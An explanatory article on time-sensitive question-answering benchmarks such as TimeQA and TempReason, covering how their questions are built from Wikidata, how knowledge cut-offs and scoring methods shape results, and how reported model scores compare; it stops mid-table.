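# Time-sensitive question-answering benchmarks: what TimeQA, TempReason, FreshQA and others measure, and how knowledge cut-offs shape their results

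## What makes a question time-sensitive, and what is a knowledge cut-off?

A question is time-sensitive if its correct answer depends on the date it refers to or the date it is asked. Examples are "Who runs this company?" and "Which team does this player play for?" Researchers test language models (programs that learn from large bodies of text to produce text of their own) on such questions with benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of questions, each with a gold answer, which is the answer that counts as correct. Together, the gold answers form the answer key, which is correct as of some date.

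The career of the footballer Lionel Messi will serve as the example. He played for Barcelona's first team from 2004 to 2021 and for Paris Saint-Germain from 2021 to 2023, when he joined Inter Miami. He was still there on 28 November 2026, when Saint Romain (2026), in *Inter Miami desperdició un año de Messi*, went through the decisions behind the club's early exit from the play-offs. Someone could ask:

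- Which team did Messi play for in 2010?
- Which team does Messi play for?
- Which team did Messi play for after Barcelona?

A question that names its date or period, such as "Which team did Messi play for in 2010?", is a time-situated question. Its answer, Barcelona, will not change. "Which team does Messi play for?" gives no date, so the answer depends on when it is asked. In 2022 it was Paris Saint-Germain, now it is Inter Miami, and it will change again when he moves or retires. *PAT-Questions* (Meem, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) calls such questions present-anchored and notes that somebody has to keep their gold answers up to date. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses both terms and sorts time-sensitive questions by whether they state their time.

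"Which team did Messi play for after Barcelona?" asks about order and names no year, but his spell at Barcelona fixes the time, so the answer stays Paris Saint-Germain. Ouyang and colleagues therefore discuss questions of this type, such as who was president before Obama, together with the time-situated ones. But the answer to a question about order can still change. The answer to "Which team did Messi play for before his current team?" was Barcelona in 2022 and is Paris Saint-Germain today.

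An older definition is stricter. Chen, Wang and Wang (2021), in *A Dataset for Answering Time-Sensitive Questions*, introduced TimeQA, a benchmark of questions about dated facts in Wikipedia articles, and they set three conditions for a time-sensitive question:

1. It contains a time specifier, such as "in 2007" or "before 2010".
2. Changing the specifier changes the answer.
3. Answering it requires temporal reasoning, that is, working out the answer from dates, durations and the order of events.

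Present-anchored questions fail the first condition, so this definition covers only the time-situated part of the field. The second condition removes questions whose date doesn't affect the answer. Chen and colleagues give the example of a question about the last Harry Potter novel "in 2007". There is only one last novel, so the year adds nothing and no other year could replace it. The condition has to mean that some change of date alters the answer, since moving the Messi question from 2010 to 2012 leaves the answer as Barcelona. The third condition is meant to exclude questions like those in SQuAD, a well-known reading test, where the date in the question usually repeats a phrase in the passage and a model can find the answer by matching words. Whether a question meets this condition depends as much on the accompanying text as on the question. "Which team did LeBron James play for in 2007?"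 takes some reasoning if the only evidence is "Cleveland Cavaliers (2003–2010)", but none if the article has a sentence about his 2007 season in Cleveland.

### How a dated fact becomes a question

TimeQA and several later benchmarks take their facts from Wikidata, a structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. A Wikidata statement has a subject, a property and a value, and contributors can add details called qualifiers. Falquet and Aljalbout (2026), in *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers*, give the example of George C. Scott's marriage to Colleen Dewhurst, which began in 1960 and ended in 1965. The subject is Scott, the property is "spouse", the value is Dewhurst, and the two years are qualifiers. Without the years, the statement would mean that the two are married now. Only about a fifth of Wikidata's statements had any qualifier at the start of 2025 (roughly 332 million of 1.62 billion),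 and not all qualifiers are dates, so benchmark makers who need start and end years can use only a small part of the database.

In *Towards Benchmarking and Improving the Temporal Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models*, Tan, Ng and Bing (2023) write such facts in five parts: subject, relation, object, start and end. Messi's time in Paris becomes (Lionel Messi, member of sports team, Paris Saint-Germain, 2021, 2023). To make a question about a particular time, a program hides the object and picks a date between the start and end. A question about the present needs today's date instead. For a question about order, the program sorts Messi's clubs by date and moves one place along the list from the club named in the question.

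A question about a single year can have more than one correct answer. Messi had two clubs in 2021, so either fits a question about that year. Tan and colleagues' list of his clubs starts his time with Barcelona's first team in 2005, but other records have 2004, and in those years he also played for the club's C team and its reserves. A question about 2004 could therefore have three defensible answers. When a fact has no end date, it is only certain to hold on the day the database was copied. The same list ends with Paris Saint-Germain "from 2021 till now", which was true in November 2022, the date of the Wikidata copy they used, but stopped being true the next year.

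### Three jobs, and how recall can replace them

Tan and colleagues, who introduced the TempReason benchmark, divide answering a time-sensitive question into three tasks. Answer retrieval is finding the candidates, such as the clubs Messi has played for. Time grounding is finding the dates when each candidate applied, such as 2004 to 2021 for Barcelona and 2021 to 2023 for Paris Saint-Germain. Temporal reasoning is choosing the candidate that fits the time in the question. For 2010, that is Barcelona, because 2010 falls between 2004 and 2021 and within no other club's dates.

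A person who knows nothing about football and has a list of the clubs would go through these steps, but a model does not have to. Its training data probably contains thousands of sentences that mention Messi, Barcelona and 2010 together, and it may have stored the answer as a single association. It can then produce "Barcelona" without listing other clubs, dating anything or comparing years. Recall, which means answering from facts stored during training, can therefore make time grounding and temporal reasoning unnecessary and reduce answer retrieval to fetching one remembered name.

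Tan and colleagues note that a model can answer a question about the order of events in more than one way. It can date both events and compare them, as the question seems to require, or it can pick up a verbal cue such as "after". Many newspapers reported in August 2021 that Messi had left Barcelona for Paris, so a model may recall his team "after Barcelona" as easily as his team "in 2010". The answer is the same either way, so a tester who sees only the answer cannot tell which method the model used.

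The form of the test also affects how much the model has to do. In a closed-book test, the model is given only the question and must recall both the candidate answers and their dates. Tan and colleagues consider recalling Messi's career the hardest part of the Messi questions. In an open-book test, the model is also given text, such as the Wikipedia article on Messi, or may search for it. The text then contains the candidates, usually with their dates, and the model has to find them and choose. It can still answer from memory instead of using the text.

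A model can get an open-book question wrong because the text it is given is out of date. Ouyang and colleagues gave models passages retrieved from a collection that held both current and outdated versions of Wikipedia articles. Performance fell by at least 20% when an outdated passage appeared alongside the current one. Models with no useful passage tended to admit that they did not know, but an outdated passage made them much more likely to give a confident wrong answer.

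### The knowledge cut-off

A model learns facts during training, which adjusts its internal numbers to fit the training text. Those numbers normally stay fixed once the model is in use. The knowledge cut-off is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. If a model's data ends in mid-2022, it includes Messi playing for Paris Saint-Germain but not his later move to Inter Miami. If asked today which team he plays for, the model can at best name Paris Saint-Germain or respond that its information may be out of date, unless it can search.

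Model makers usually publish a cut-off date, the declared cut-off. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives that model's declared cut-off as June 2026, less than three months before its release on 1 September. OpenAI's equivalent page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 30 April 2026.

Even a declared cut-off can involve two dates. Anthropic lists February 2025 as the "reliable" cut-off for Claude Haiku 4.5, meaning the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". The training data runs to July 2025, according to Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* A fact from May 2025 therefore falls after the first date but before the second, and a tester has to decide which date to use.

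A model also has an effective cut-off, the date at which tests show that its knowledge falls away, which can differ by source or topic. After Cristiano Ronaldo had moved to Saudi Arabia, Meem and colleagues asked several models which team he was playing for. GPT-3.5, with a declared cut-off of January 2022, answered Manchester United, which was correct for that date. Llama-2-7B had a later declared cut-off, September 2022, but answered Juventus, which he had left about a year before that date, in August 2021. One question proves little about a model, and Llama-2-7B was a small one, but a declared cut-off does not guarantee that a model will use the newest fact in its data. The older fact may have appeared in many more sentences in that data.

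Facts from before the cut-off raise the problem of contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains a benchmark's questions or the facts that answer them. Leaked facts are much harder to avoid than leaked questions here, because the benchmarks draw on Wikipedia and Wikidata and the models train on Wikipedia too. *Towards Robust Evaluation* (Srivastava and Memon, 2024), a survey of question-answering tests, describes models that answer without any search as carrying the knowledge of their training text inside them. Whether leaked facts spoil a test depends on its purpose. They are not a problem in a test of what a model has learned about football, but in a test of reasoning about dates, they mean the model can recall an answer instead of working it out.

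### Scoring an answer

The two usual scores compare words. Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to a gold answer after simple clean-up, such as ignoring capital letters and punctuation. F1 gives partial credit. As Srivastava and Memon define it, precision is the number of correct words divided by the number of words in the model's answer, and recall is the number of correct words divided by the number in the gold answer. (This "recall" is a term of scoring and has nothing to do with memory.) F1 is their harmonic mean:

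F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the question is which team Messi played for in 2010, and the gold answer is "FC Barcelona".

| Model's answer | EM | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC Barcelona | 1 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1.00 |
| FC Barcelona C | 0 | 2/3 | 2/2 | 0.80 |
| Barcelona | 0 | 1/1 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| Messi played for FC Barcelona in 2010 | 0 | 2/7 | 2/2 | 0.44 |
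| Paris Saint-Germain | 0 | 0/3 | 0/2 | 0.00 |

"FC Barcelona C" is the wrong team, but it gets a higher F1 score than two answers that any football fan would accept. Benchmark makers can reduce this problem by listing several gold answers. Chen and colleagues compare each answer with every gold answer and keep the best score, so "Barcelona" would get full marks if the list included it. Strict scoring still lowers models' results. Srivastava and Memon cite a study in which question-answering systems scored 23% higher on average when people judged the answers.

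Neither score accounts for time. If a question asks which club Messi played for in a given year, "Paris Saint-Germain" gets zero when the year is wrong, and so does "Real Madrid", where he never played. An answer that was correct until last month also gets zero. A tester needs the old answers as well as the current one to tell an outdated answer from an invented one, which is why Ouyang and colleagues keep them.

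Readers need three dates to interpret any result on these benchmarks: the date of the fact, the date of the answer key and the model's cut-off. Messi joined Inter Miami in 2023. If an answer key from November 2022 listed Paris Saint-Germain as his current club, a model with a mid-2022 cut-off could score a point for an answer that is now wrong, while a model with a June 2026 cut-off would lose the point for naming Inter Miami.

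## What does TimeQA measure?

TimeQA tests whether a model can read a Wikipedia article and work out what was true at a particular date. Chen and colleagues released it in 2021, when the best model got fewer than half of the harder questions right. Researchers were still publishing scores on it in August 2026. Recent scores on the harder questions range from below 40% to above 95%, in large part because the models read different material before answering.

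### From Wikidata to 5,000 timelines

Chen and colleagues started with Wikidata statements that have a start date, an end date or a single date. They grouped these into what they call time-evolving facts, each of which is a timeline with one subject, one relation and a list of dated values. In one of their examples, LeBron James's timeline for "member of sports team" lists the Cleveland Cavaliers from 2003 to 2010, the Miami Heat from 2010 to 2014, Cleveland again until 2018, and then the Los Angeles Lakers. The researchers left out numeric values, such as the population of Denver, because Wikipedia's text seldom repeats them. That gave them about 150,000 timelines.

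Because TimeQA is a reading test, the answers also have to be in the text, so a program searched the subject's Wikipedia article for each value. For example, it counted the Miami Heat as present if the article linked to the team's page or contained its exact name or a close match. Otherwise, it marked that segment of the timeline unanswerable. The researchers dropped any timeline with more than half of its segments unanswerable. Some relations, such as "play for", still dominated the remaining timelines, so the researchers kept only a sample of the timelines for those relations, which left about 5,500 timelines in total.

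This matching shows that a name appears in the article, but not that the article gives dates for it. Chen and colleagues therefore paid crowd workers to compare timelines with articles, at a dollar for each task of about five minutes. A worker could correct a value, mark it unanswerable, or fill in an answer that the program had missed because the article used a different name. The workers revised 41.6% of the segments. That figure overstates how often Wikidata is wrong, since many revisions could reflect a missing date or a variant name in the article, but a benchmark that relied on the automatic matching alone would have had many bad questions. After a last round of filtering, 5,060 timelines remained, with an average of four segments each.

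The workers followed fairly generous rules for deciding whether an article dates a fact. A year alone was enough for a question about a month in that year. Workers could also infer dates. If one event happened in 1987 and another "after two years", they could date the second to 1989. If someone went to university in 1987, they could infer graduation in 1991. That assumes a four-year degree, so some gold answers may depend on assumptions that a careful reader wouldn't make.

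### Easy and hard questions

The researchers wrote two to five question templates for each relation, and a program filled in the names and a time expression starting with a word such as "in", "between", "before" or "after". They made an easy and a hard version of the benchmark from the same timelines, and the two differ in which dates the program picks. For James's first period in Cleveland, the questions could be:

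- Easy: Which team did LeBron James play for from 2003 to 2010?
- Hard: Which team did LeBron James play for in 2007?

An easy question uses the boundary of an interval. The article probably contains those years next to the answer, so a model can often find the answer by matching text. A hard question uses a time inside the interval. The year 2007 may appear nowhere near the word "Cleveland", so the model has to work out that it falls between 2003 and 2010. In Chen and colleagues' example, the interval runs from June 1775 to June 1778 and the program picks July 1776.

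*Learning to Reason Over Time* (Bazaga, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) quotes a question from each version. The easy one is "What position did George Washington hold in June 1775?" Congress appointed him to command the Continental Army that month. The hard one is "George Washington took which position before 1778?" Read literally, it has several correct answers, because he had also been a delegate to the Continental Congress by then.

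Questions about what came before or after a date are a small part of TimeQA's hard version. *STAIR* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the hard version's 3,078 test questions by type: 1,411 ask about a point in time, 1,285 about a period that doesn't exactly match the interval in which a fact held, 248 about what came before a date and 134 about what came after one. Nearly nine in ten therefore require checking which interval a date or period falls in. Tan and colleagues point out that TimeQA has no questions that order one event relative to another, such as which team Messi played for after Barcelona.

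Each version has about 20,000 questions, of which about 3,000 are for testing. The articles average about 1,860 tokens (words or pieces of words). The dates range from 1367 to 2018, according to Tan and colleagues.

In the test set, 384 of the 2,997 easy questions and 465 of the hard ones have no answer in the article, and a model gets the point for these only if it declines to answer. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, asked GPT-4o who the actress Anna Karina's spouse was from 1966 to 1967. It answered "Pierre Fabre", but she had divorced in 1965 and the question has no answer.

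In that case there was no husband to name. Other questions can be labeled "unanswerable" just because the article doesn't date the fact, and a model that supplies the true answer from memory scores zero on them. Because declining an unanswerable question counts as correct, a model that declined every question would get 13% on the easy version and 15% on the hard one.

### The original results

Chen and colleagues tested two models from 2020 that could handle long texts. BigBird picks out a run of words from the article as its answer. FiD cuts the article into short passages, processes each one together with the question, and then writes an answer using all of them.

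Both models scored below 20% exact match (EM) when trained only on TimeQA. Training only on large sets of general questions worked better, but the best model still reached only 33.7% on easy questions and 27.7% on hard ones. FiD did best when it trained on general questions first and TimeQA second, scoring 60.5% on easy questions and 46.8% on hard ones. Crowd workers who answered from the same articles scored 89% and 87%. FiD therefore scored nearly fourteen points lower on hard questions than on easy ones, while people scored only two points lower. Chen and colleagues took this as evidence that the model was weak at temporal reasoning.

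Workers also rewrote some of the template questions in more natural language, to test whether the wording mattered. BigBird, which had trained only on template questions, dropped from 51.2 to 45.5 on easy questions and from 42.4 to 36.5 on hard ones. Part of the drop may have come from the mix of relations, which was more even in the rewritten questions.

In all of these tests the model received the right article. When BigBird had to search all of Wikipedia instead, it correctly answered only about 14% of the easy questions and 11% of the hard ones. The search was the main obstacle, because its top result was the right passage for fewer than three questions in ten, and skill with dates doesn't help a model that has the wrong passage.

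Chen and colleagues then tested consistency by taking questions the model had answered correctly and changing the date three times within the same interval. If James played for Cleveland from 2003 to 2010, for example, the answer should be the same for 2005, 2007 and 2009. The model kept its correct answer for only 66% of the questions. For the other third, its answer depended on the particular date, so it can't have been working reliably from the start and end of the interval. If the same share applied to the whole hard test set, FiD's 46.8% would fall to about 31%. This measure is stricter than EM, which gives full credit for a correct answer on one date even if the model fails on others in the same interval.

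### Where the model went wrong

Even the easy questions were harder when the article left the date implicit. About two-thirds of them name a time that appears in the article word for word, and FiD got over 64% of those right. On the rest it got 49%. Chen and colleagues put the errors into three groups:

- Temporal reasoning. The article mentions May 2010 and then something that happened "one year after that". The model has to do the addition to get May 2011.
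- Commonsense reasoning. The article mentions the 2012 London Olympics and then "the next Olympic game". The model has to know that the Summer Olympics come every four years, which makes it 2016.
- Termination reasoning. The article has a player joining team A in 2017 and signing for team B in 2019, with no word about leaving A. The model has to infer that his time at A ended in 2019, because a player can't normally be at both.

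The third kind is probably the most awkward, because Wikipedia articles often record when something began but leave the reader to infer when it ended. That inference is fairly safe for football clubs but much less so for jobs and political offices, since people can hold two at once.

The results for different relations also suggest that explicit dates matter a lot. FiD and BigBird did much better on "director of", which had only 30 training examples, than on "position held", which had over 500. Chen and colleagues attribute this to articles being more likely to state the dates for directors.

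### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AdapTime*, tested general-purpose language models on TimeQA without any special training. Their method, published in April 2026, offers the model three steps:

1. Reformulate: split the question into simpler ones, such as which positions a footballer ever held and which of them he held between 1966 and 1969.
2. Rewrite: turn the relevant parts of the article into a timeline.
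3. Review: find sentences that support the answer, and change the answer if they don't.

The model plans its own steps, following a prompt with instructions to split a complex question, write a timeline if the article's is unclear, and review an uncertain answer.

With this method, DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.4 EM on easy questions and 77.7 on hard ones, up from 80.8 and 68.8 without it. Most of that gain came from letting the model reason at all, because an ordinary instruction to think step by step already gave 85.3 and 75.6. Deng and colleagues used a random sample of 1,000 questions from each version, so each score has a sampling error of a little over one point. The method's 0.1-point gain over the step-by-step instruction on easy questions is therefore within sampling error, and its 2.1-point gain on hard ones is a small improvement. The choice of model made a far bigger difference. With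 the same method, Qwen-3-8B scored 72.7 and 66.5, and LLaMA-3-8B only 41.5 and 33.3.

One of their worked examples shows how the annotation rules can affect whether an answer is marked correct. The question is where the Russian scientist Mikhail Lomonosov was studying in January 1736. According to the article, he finished in Moscow and won a scholarship to the St. Petersburg Academy "in 1736", with no month given. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the model judged the text inconclusive and answered "Unknown". With AdapTime it answered St. Petersburg, which matches the gold answer. "Unknown" seems the more careful reading, but it is marked wrong because the rules accept a year as enough to answer a question about a month. The example also includes a list of possible answers. If the other questions did too, the model's task was easier than having to find and word the answers itself.

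Zhou and colleagues got much lower scores in February 2026. They gave GPT-4o the original article and let it answer freely, and it scored 40.0 on easy questions and 30.0 on hard ones. The reasoning model o4-mini scored 44.1 and 37.1. Both models scored below FiD's 2021 results, but this is weak evidence that they are worse at reading. FiD had learned the form of the answers by training on thousands of TimeQA questions, and EM can mark a correct answer wrong if it is worded differently. On a measure that gives credit for shared words, o4-mini scored 0.634 out of 1 on the easy version.

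Other recent papers report scores above 90 on easy questions, but their models didn't read the articles. *NeSTR* (Liang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines the task's context as a set of factual statements with explicit time stamps. One statement might be "2003–2010: LeBron James's team is Cleveland Cavaliers". The model rewrites the statements in a logical notation, draws a conclusion, checks it and revises it if needed. This method raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 73.4 to 93.7 on easy questions and from 44.7 to 81.7 on hard ones.

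Dai and colleagues built a system in which a program, rather than the language model, compares the dates and selects the answer. The model mainly helps to interpret difficult questions. With this system, GPT-4o-mini scored 96.6 and 84.0. The program's fixed rules could settle 77% of the easy questions without calling a language model, but only 28% of the hard ones. Dai and colleagues also found that NeSTR's prompts on TimeQA contain about 550 tokens, including instructions, which makes them less than a third as long as a whole article.

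Bazaga and colleagues achieved the highest scores with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on TimeQA and two similar benchmarks. It scored 97.9 on easy questions and 96.1 on hard ones. Crowd workers scored 89 and 87, but the comparison is unfair because the workers read articles, whereas Bazaga and colleagues used timelines instead of the raw documents, according to Deng and colleagues.

Training can also teach a model patterns in a dataset's gold answers. One question in Bazaga and colleagues' data asks which team the footballer Taylor Graham played for in May 2007. The model's list has the New York Red Bulls for 2006–2007 and the Seattle Sounders for 2007–2008. The list doesn't show which team is correct, but the gold answer is Seattle. A model that has seen many such cases can learn to choose the later team, which will raise its score without improving its understanding of dates.

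| Source | Model and method | What it reads | Easy EM | Hard EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | FiD, trained on TimeQA | Article | 60.5 | 46.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | Crowd workers | Article | 89.0 | 87.0 |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-4o | Question only | 21.6 | 20.7 |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-4o | Article | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| Zhou and colleagues | o4-mini | Article | 44.1 | 37.1 |
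| Deng and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 with AdapTime | Article | 85.4 | 77.7 |
| Liang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini with NeSTR | Dated statements | 93.7 | 81.7 |
| Dai and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini with STAIR | Dated statements | 96.6 | 84.0 |
| Bazaga and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, trained on TimeQA and others | Dated statements | 97.9 | 96.1 |

The same model can get very different scores with a plain prompt. Liang and colleagues report 13.0 and 15.1 for Qwen2.5-7B before they apply their method, while Bazaga and colleagues report 70.9 and 53.2 before any training. A model that declined every question would get almost exactly the lower pair of scores, so Qwen2.5-7B probably did that in Liang and colleagues' test. The table includes none of the newest models, which would probably do better in any of these set-ups.

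### Reading, recall and current knowledge

When a model is given the full article, TimeQA tests answer retrieval, time grounding and temporal reasoning, the three tasks that Tan and colleagues distinguish. When it is given a list of dated statements, it only has to compare dates, because the retrieval and grounding have already been done. A score of 84 from a list is therefore not directly comparable to a score of 78 from an article.

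Even when a model is given the article, it may answer from memory. GPT-4o scored 21.6 on easy questions and 20.7 on hard ones without an article, more than half its scores with one. Some of those points may come from declining to answer questions that were unanswerable, so it is uncertain how many came from memory. But the benchmark's dates stop in 2018, before the cut-off of every language model in the table, so any of them could have learned the answers in training. To find out whether a model is using the article, a tester has to change the article's contents, as researchers have done with GPT-4.

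Every question in TimeQA is tied to a specified time, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model's knowledge is current. A model whose training data ended in 2019 would be at no disadvantage. It could answer every question about LeBron James correctly even if it couldn't name his current team.

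## What does TempReason measure?

TempReason uses the same kind of question as TimeQA, but it tests models with no added information, with a Wikipedia page, and with a list of all the relevant dated facts. The differences between the three scores suggest where the errors come from. Tan and colleagues released the benchmark in 2023, largely to correct the faults of an earlier one, TempLAMA.

### The trouble with TempLAMA

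TempLAMA (2022) also takes its facts from Wikidata, and its questions are closed-book. They cover only 2010 to 2020, and many facts change little in that time. For example, Messi played for Barcelona throughout, so a question about his club has the same answer for any of those years.

Tan and colleagues found that for 70.69% of TempLAMA's questions, the correct answer is the one that occurs most often for that subject. A model that had learned only the most common answer for each subject, and ignored the dates, could therefore score about 70%.

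They also objected that models handle recent years better than earlier ones. They tested this with 400 sums, such as "What is the year 7 years before 2011?", for each 20-year period from 1900 to 2040. T5, a small Google model that other researchers had trained on general questions, got 47.5% right for 2000–2020 but 26.1% overall. A related model, FLAN-T5-Large, got 20.0% for 2000–2020 and 8.1% overall.

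Subtracting seven from 1951 is no harder than subtracting it from 2011, so the difference probably comes from the training text, where recent years appear more often. For example, T5's vocabulary has a single unit for "2014" but splits "2021" into "20" and "21". ChatGPT, the strongest model tested in 2023, got 99.6% right and made its few mistakes on years between 1900 and 1940, so it showed almost no bias towards recent years on these simple sums.

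### Three levels

TempReason has three types of question:

- **Level 1, time to time.** "What is the time 2 years and 4 months before March 1755?" The answer is November 1752. This is date arithmetic and needs no facts about the world.
- **Level 2, time to event.** "Which team did Messi play for in December 2010?" The model has to connect a date with a fact.
- **Level 3, event to event.** "Which employer did Peter Corke work for before Queensland University of Technology?" The answer is the Australian research agency CSIRO. The question gives no date, only another fact to count from.

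TempLAMA and TimeQA have only level 2 questions, by Tan and colleagues' classification.

### Three settings

Level 1 questions are always closed-book, since no text would help. For levels 2 and 3, a model gets one of the following:

- **Closed-book:** only the question.
- **Open-book:** the question and the subject's Wikipedia page.
- **ReasonQA:** the question and every dated fact in the relevant list, such as all of Messi's clubs with their start and end dates.

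In ReasonQA the facts are in random order. If they were in date order, a model could answer "Which team did Messi play for after Barcelona?" by copying the next line, without using the dates. Tan and colleagues assumed people would score 100% in this setting, but didn't test anyone.

### How the questions were made

TempReason's facts come from a copy of Wikidata dated 20 November 2022. The dataset uses the same ten relations as TempLAMA: sports team, position held, employer, political party, school, head coach, chairperson, head of government, head of state and owner. The first three account for about 60% of the level 2 training questions.

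A program grouped the facts by subject and relation. It dropped groups with fewer than three facts so that answers would change over time, and it kept at most 2,000 subjects for each relation. Level 2 questions name a random month from the period when a fact was true, and level 3 questions ask for the fact immediately before or after another in the same group.

TempReason removes most of TempLAMA's problem by including exactly one level 2 question per fact, so Messi's long spell at Barcelona counts no more than his two years in Paris. The test set has 5,397 of these questions about 1,000 subjects. A model that always gave the same answer for a subject would get roughly one in five right, or slightly more where someone returned to an old club or job.

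The test set's dates run from 998 to 2023, but they are unlikely to be spread evenly. In the training set, about 62% of level 2 questions concern 1980 or later, and only 8.4% concern years before 1900.

Some end dates are also doubtful. One list has Hirofumi Yoshimura as governor of Osaka "from Apr 2019 to Dec 2022", although he stayed in office after that. December 2022 is probably when the data ends. This doesn't affect a question about July 2019, but the list is not a reliable record of when he left office.

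TimeQA used crowd workers to check whether the Wikipedia page contains the answer, but TempReason did not. Those workers changed about four in ten of the entries they checked, so some of TempReason's open-book questions probably can't be answered from the page. ReasonQA avoids this problem because the list of facts given to the model always contains the gold answer. Errors in Wikidata also matter little there, since the model only has to reason correctly from those facts.

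### The 2023 results

Tan and colleagues tested four models. FLAN-T5-Large and ChatGPT had no special training. The other two were versions of T5-base, which has about 220 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and the researchers trained them separately for each setting. One had ordinary training on TempReason's questions. The other, TempT5, had two additional stages:

1. Before that training, it practised filling in missing names and dates in 100,000 Wikipedia articles.
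2. Afterwards, it went through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and a program rewards or penalises them. A correct answer earned 1 point, any other answer from the subject's list cost 1 point, and anything else earned 0.

The program penalised answers that were right for some other time, such as "Paris Saint-Germain" for 2010. But a politician can hold two positions at once, so the program may sometimes have penalised a correct answer.

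The table gives EM scores.

| Level and setting | FLAN-T5-Large | ChatGPT | T5, ordinary training | TempT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, closed-book | 0.0 | 30.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Level 2, closed-book | 0.5 | 6.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Level 2, open-book | 9.4 | 8.5 | 14.8 | 15.4 |
| Level 2, ReasonQA | 57.3 | 47.5 | 82.6 | 84.8 |
| Level 3, closed-book | 0.4 | 12.0 | 12.1 | 12.3 |
| Level 3, open-book | 8.1 | 17.0 | 19.7 | 21.1 |
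| Level 3, ReasonQA | 36.3 | 49.5 | 78.2 | 81.1 |

On level 2, TempT5 scored 1.5 closed-book, 15.4 with the page and 84.8 with the list. In ReasonQA, the list setting, the model only has to choose the fact whose dates fit, so the 84.8 mainly measures temporal reasoning. The score is 69 points lower with the page because the model has to find the candidates and their dates in ordinary text. Having the page adds 14 points over answering from memory.

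The closed-book score also puts an upper limit on how much memory could have helped in the other two settings. A model that gets 1.5% of answers right from memory can't have relied much on memory to score 84.8 in another setting. This reasoning applies only to models with very low closed-book scores. A recent model may already know many of these careers, so its ReasonQA score is hard to interpret without a closed-book score.

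The 69-point drop probably exaggerates how badly TempT5 reads. Its open-book input was limited to 1,024 tokens, and the Wikipedia articles in TimeQA average about 1,860. If TempReason's pages are similar, the answer was often in a part the model never received.

Many of TempT5's remaining ReasonQA errors involved changes within a single year. It scored 86.9 when only one answer fitted the year in the question, and 80.5 when several did and the month was needed to choose between them. When asked which position Yoshimura held in July 2019, it answered mayor of Osaka, although the list showed that he had stopped being mayor in March and become governor in April.

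### The parliament shortcut

When given only the question, trained models did better on level 3 than on level 2. TempT5, for example, scored 12.3 on level 3 and 1.5 on level 2. This is odd, because a level 3 question seems to require at least as much knowledge as a level 2 question.

Tan and colleagues traced the difference to one relation, "position held". On level 3 questions, TempT5 scored 51.4 closed-book for that relation and 0.6 for all the others. One question asks what position Nicholas Budgen held before he became "Member of the 46th Parliament of the United Kingdom". Wikidata treats membership of each parliament as a separate position, so the answer is "Member of the 45th Parliament of the United Kingdom". A model can answer correctly by changing 46 to 45, without knowing who Budgen was or when either parliament sat.

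These figures imply that more than nine in ten of TempT5's correct closed-book answers on level 3 were to "position held" questions. The shortcut does use the order of parliaments, since the 45th came before the 46th, but it would give the wrong answer for someone who had missed a parliament in between.

The shortcut could work in the other settings too. In ReasonQA, a model could look for "45th" in the list and ignore the dates. A tester who wants to know whether a model compares dates should therefore score these questions separately. Level 2 questions don't have this weakness, because they name a month rather than a numbered parliament. TempT5's closed-book scores on Level 2 questions were 1.6 for "position held" and 1.3 for everything else.

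### Results by period

Tan and colleagues also broke down the level 2 ReasonQA results by date, this time using F1. They tested ChatGPT on only 200 examples in each setting, because it was not free to use. The last column estimates how many of those 200 fell in each period, assuming the same mix of dates as in the training set.

| Period | FLAN-T5-Large | TempT5 | ChatGPT | ChatGPT questions (estimate) |
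|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1900 | 69.5 | 85.6 | 77.8 | 17 |
| 1900–1920 | 67.9 | 87.5 | 78.7 | 8 |
| 1920–1940 | 65.3 | 87.6 | 43.8 | 13 |
| 1940–1960 | 71.9 | 88.7 | 47.9 | 15 |
| 1960–1980 | 68.0 | 90.5 | 43.8 | 22 |
| 1980–2000 | 65.6 | 89.6 | 43.9 | 37 |
| 2000–2020 | 66.1 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 76 |
| 2020–2040 | 68.5 | 82.6 | 72.7 | 13 |

The TempReason paper describes ChatGPT's performance as highly variable across periods. But its best score, 78.7, is probably based on about eight questions, so one more wrong answer could have lowered it by around twelve points. The figures are too uncertain to show that ChatGPT was better at some periods than others.

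A bias towards recent years is clear when a small model has to produce a year itself, but mostly absent when it only has to compare dates on a list. FLAN-T5-Large did much better on date sums about 2000–2020 than on other date sums, but it scored about the same for every period when it was given the facts. TempT5 did slightly worse on questions about years before 1900 and after 2020, which Tan and colleagues attribute to a shortage of training examples from those periods.

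### Scores since 2023

Later papers have mostly given models either the list of facts or the page. *TimeBench* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combines ten existing tests of temporal reasoning, including TempReason with listed facts. GPT-4 scored 91.0 on level 2 and 94.0 on level 3, close to the human scores of 96.0 and 94.0. The benchmark includes only questions with fairly short texts, which may have made the task easier.

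Bazaga and colleagues also gave models dated facts, and they trained Qwen2.5-7B to write a timeline and check its reasoning against it. The trained model scored 85.5 and 91.5. Their paper compares these scores with 42.4 and 35.6 for an earlier method, TG-LLM, but Deng and colleagues list those two figures as open-book results. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from giving the model a list of facts instead of a page to read.

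With the page itself, scores are still low. DeepSeek-V3 reached 48.0 and 49.8 with AdapTime, Deng and colleagues' method.

| Source | Model | What it reads | Level 2 EM | Level 3 EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | TempT5 | Dated facts | 84.8 | 81.1 |
| Chu and colleagues | GPT-4 | Dated facts | 91.0 | 94.0 |
| Bazaga and colleagues | GPT-4o | Dated facts | 78.6 | 81.9 |
| Bazaga and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, trained | Dated facts | 85.5 | 91.5 |
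| Tan and colleagues | TempT5 | Page | 15.4 | 21.1 |
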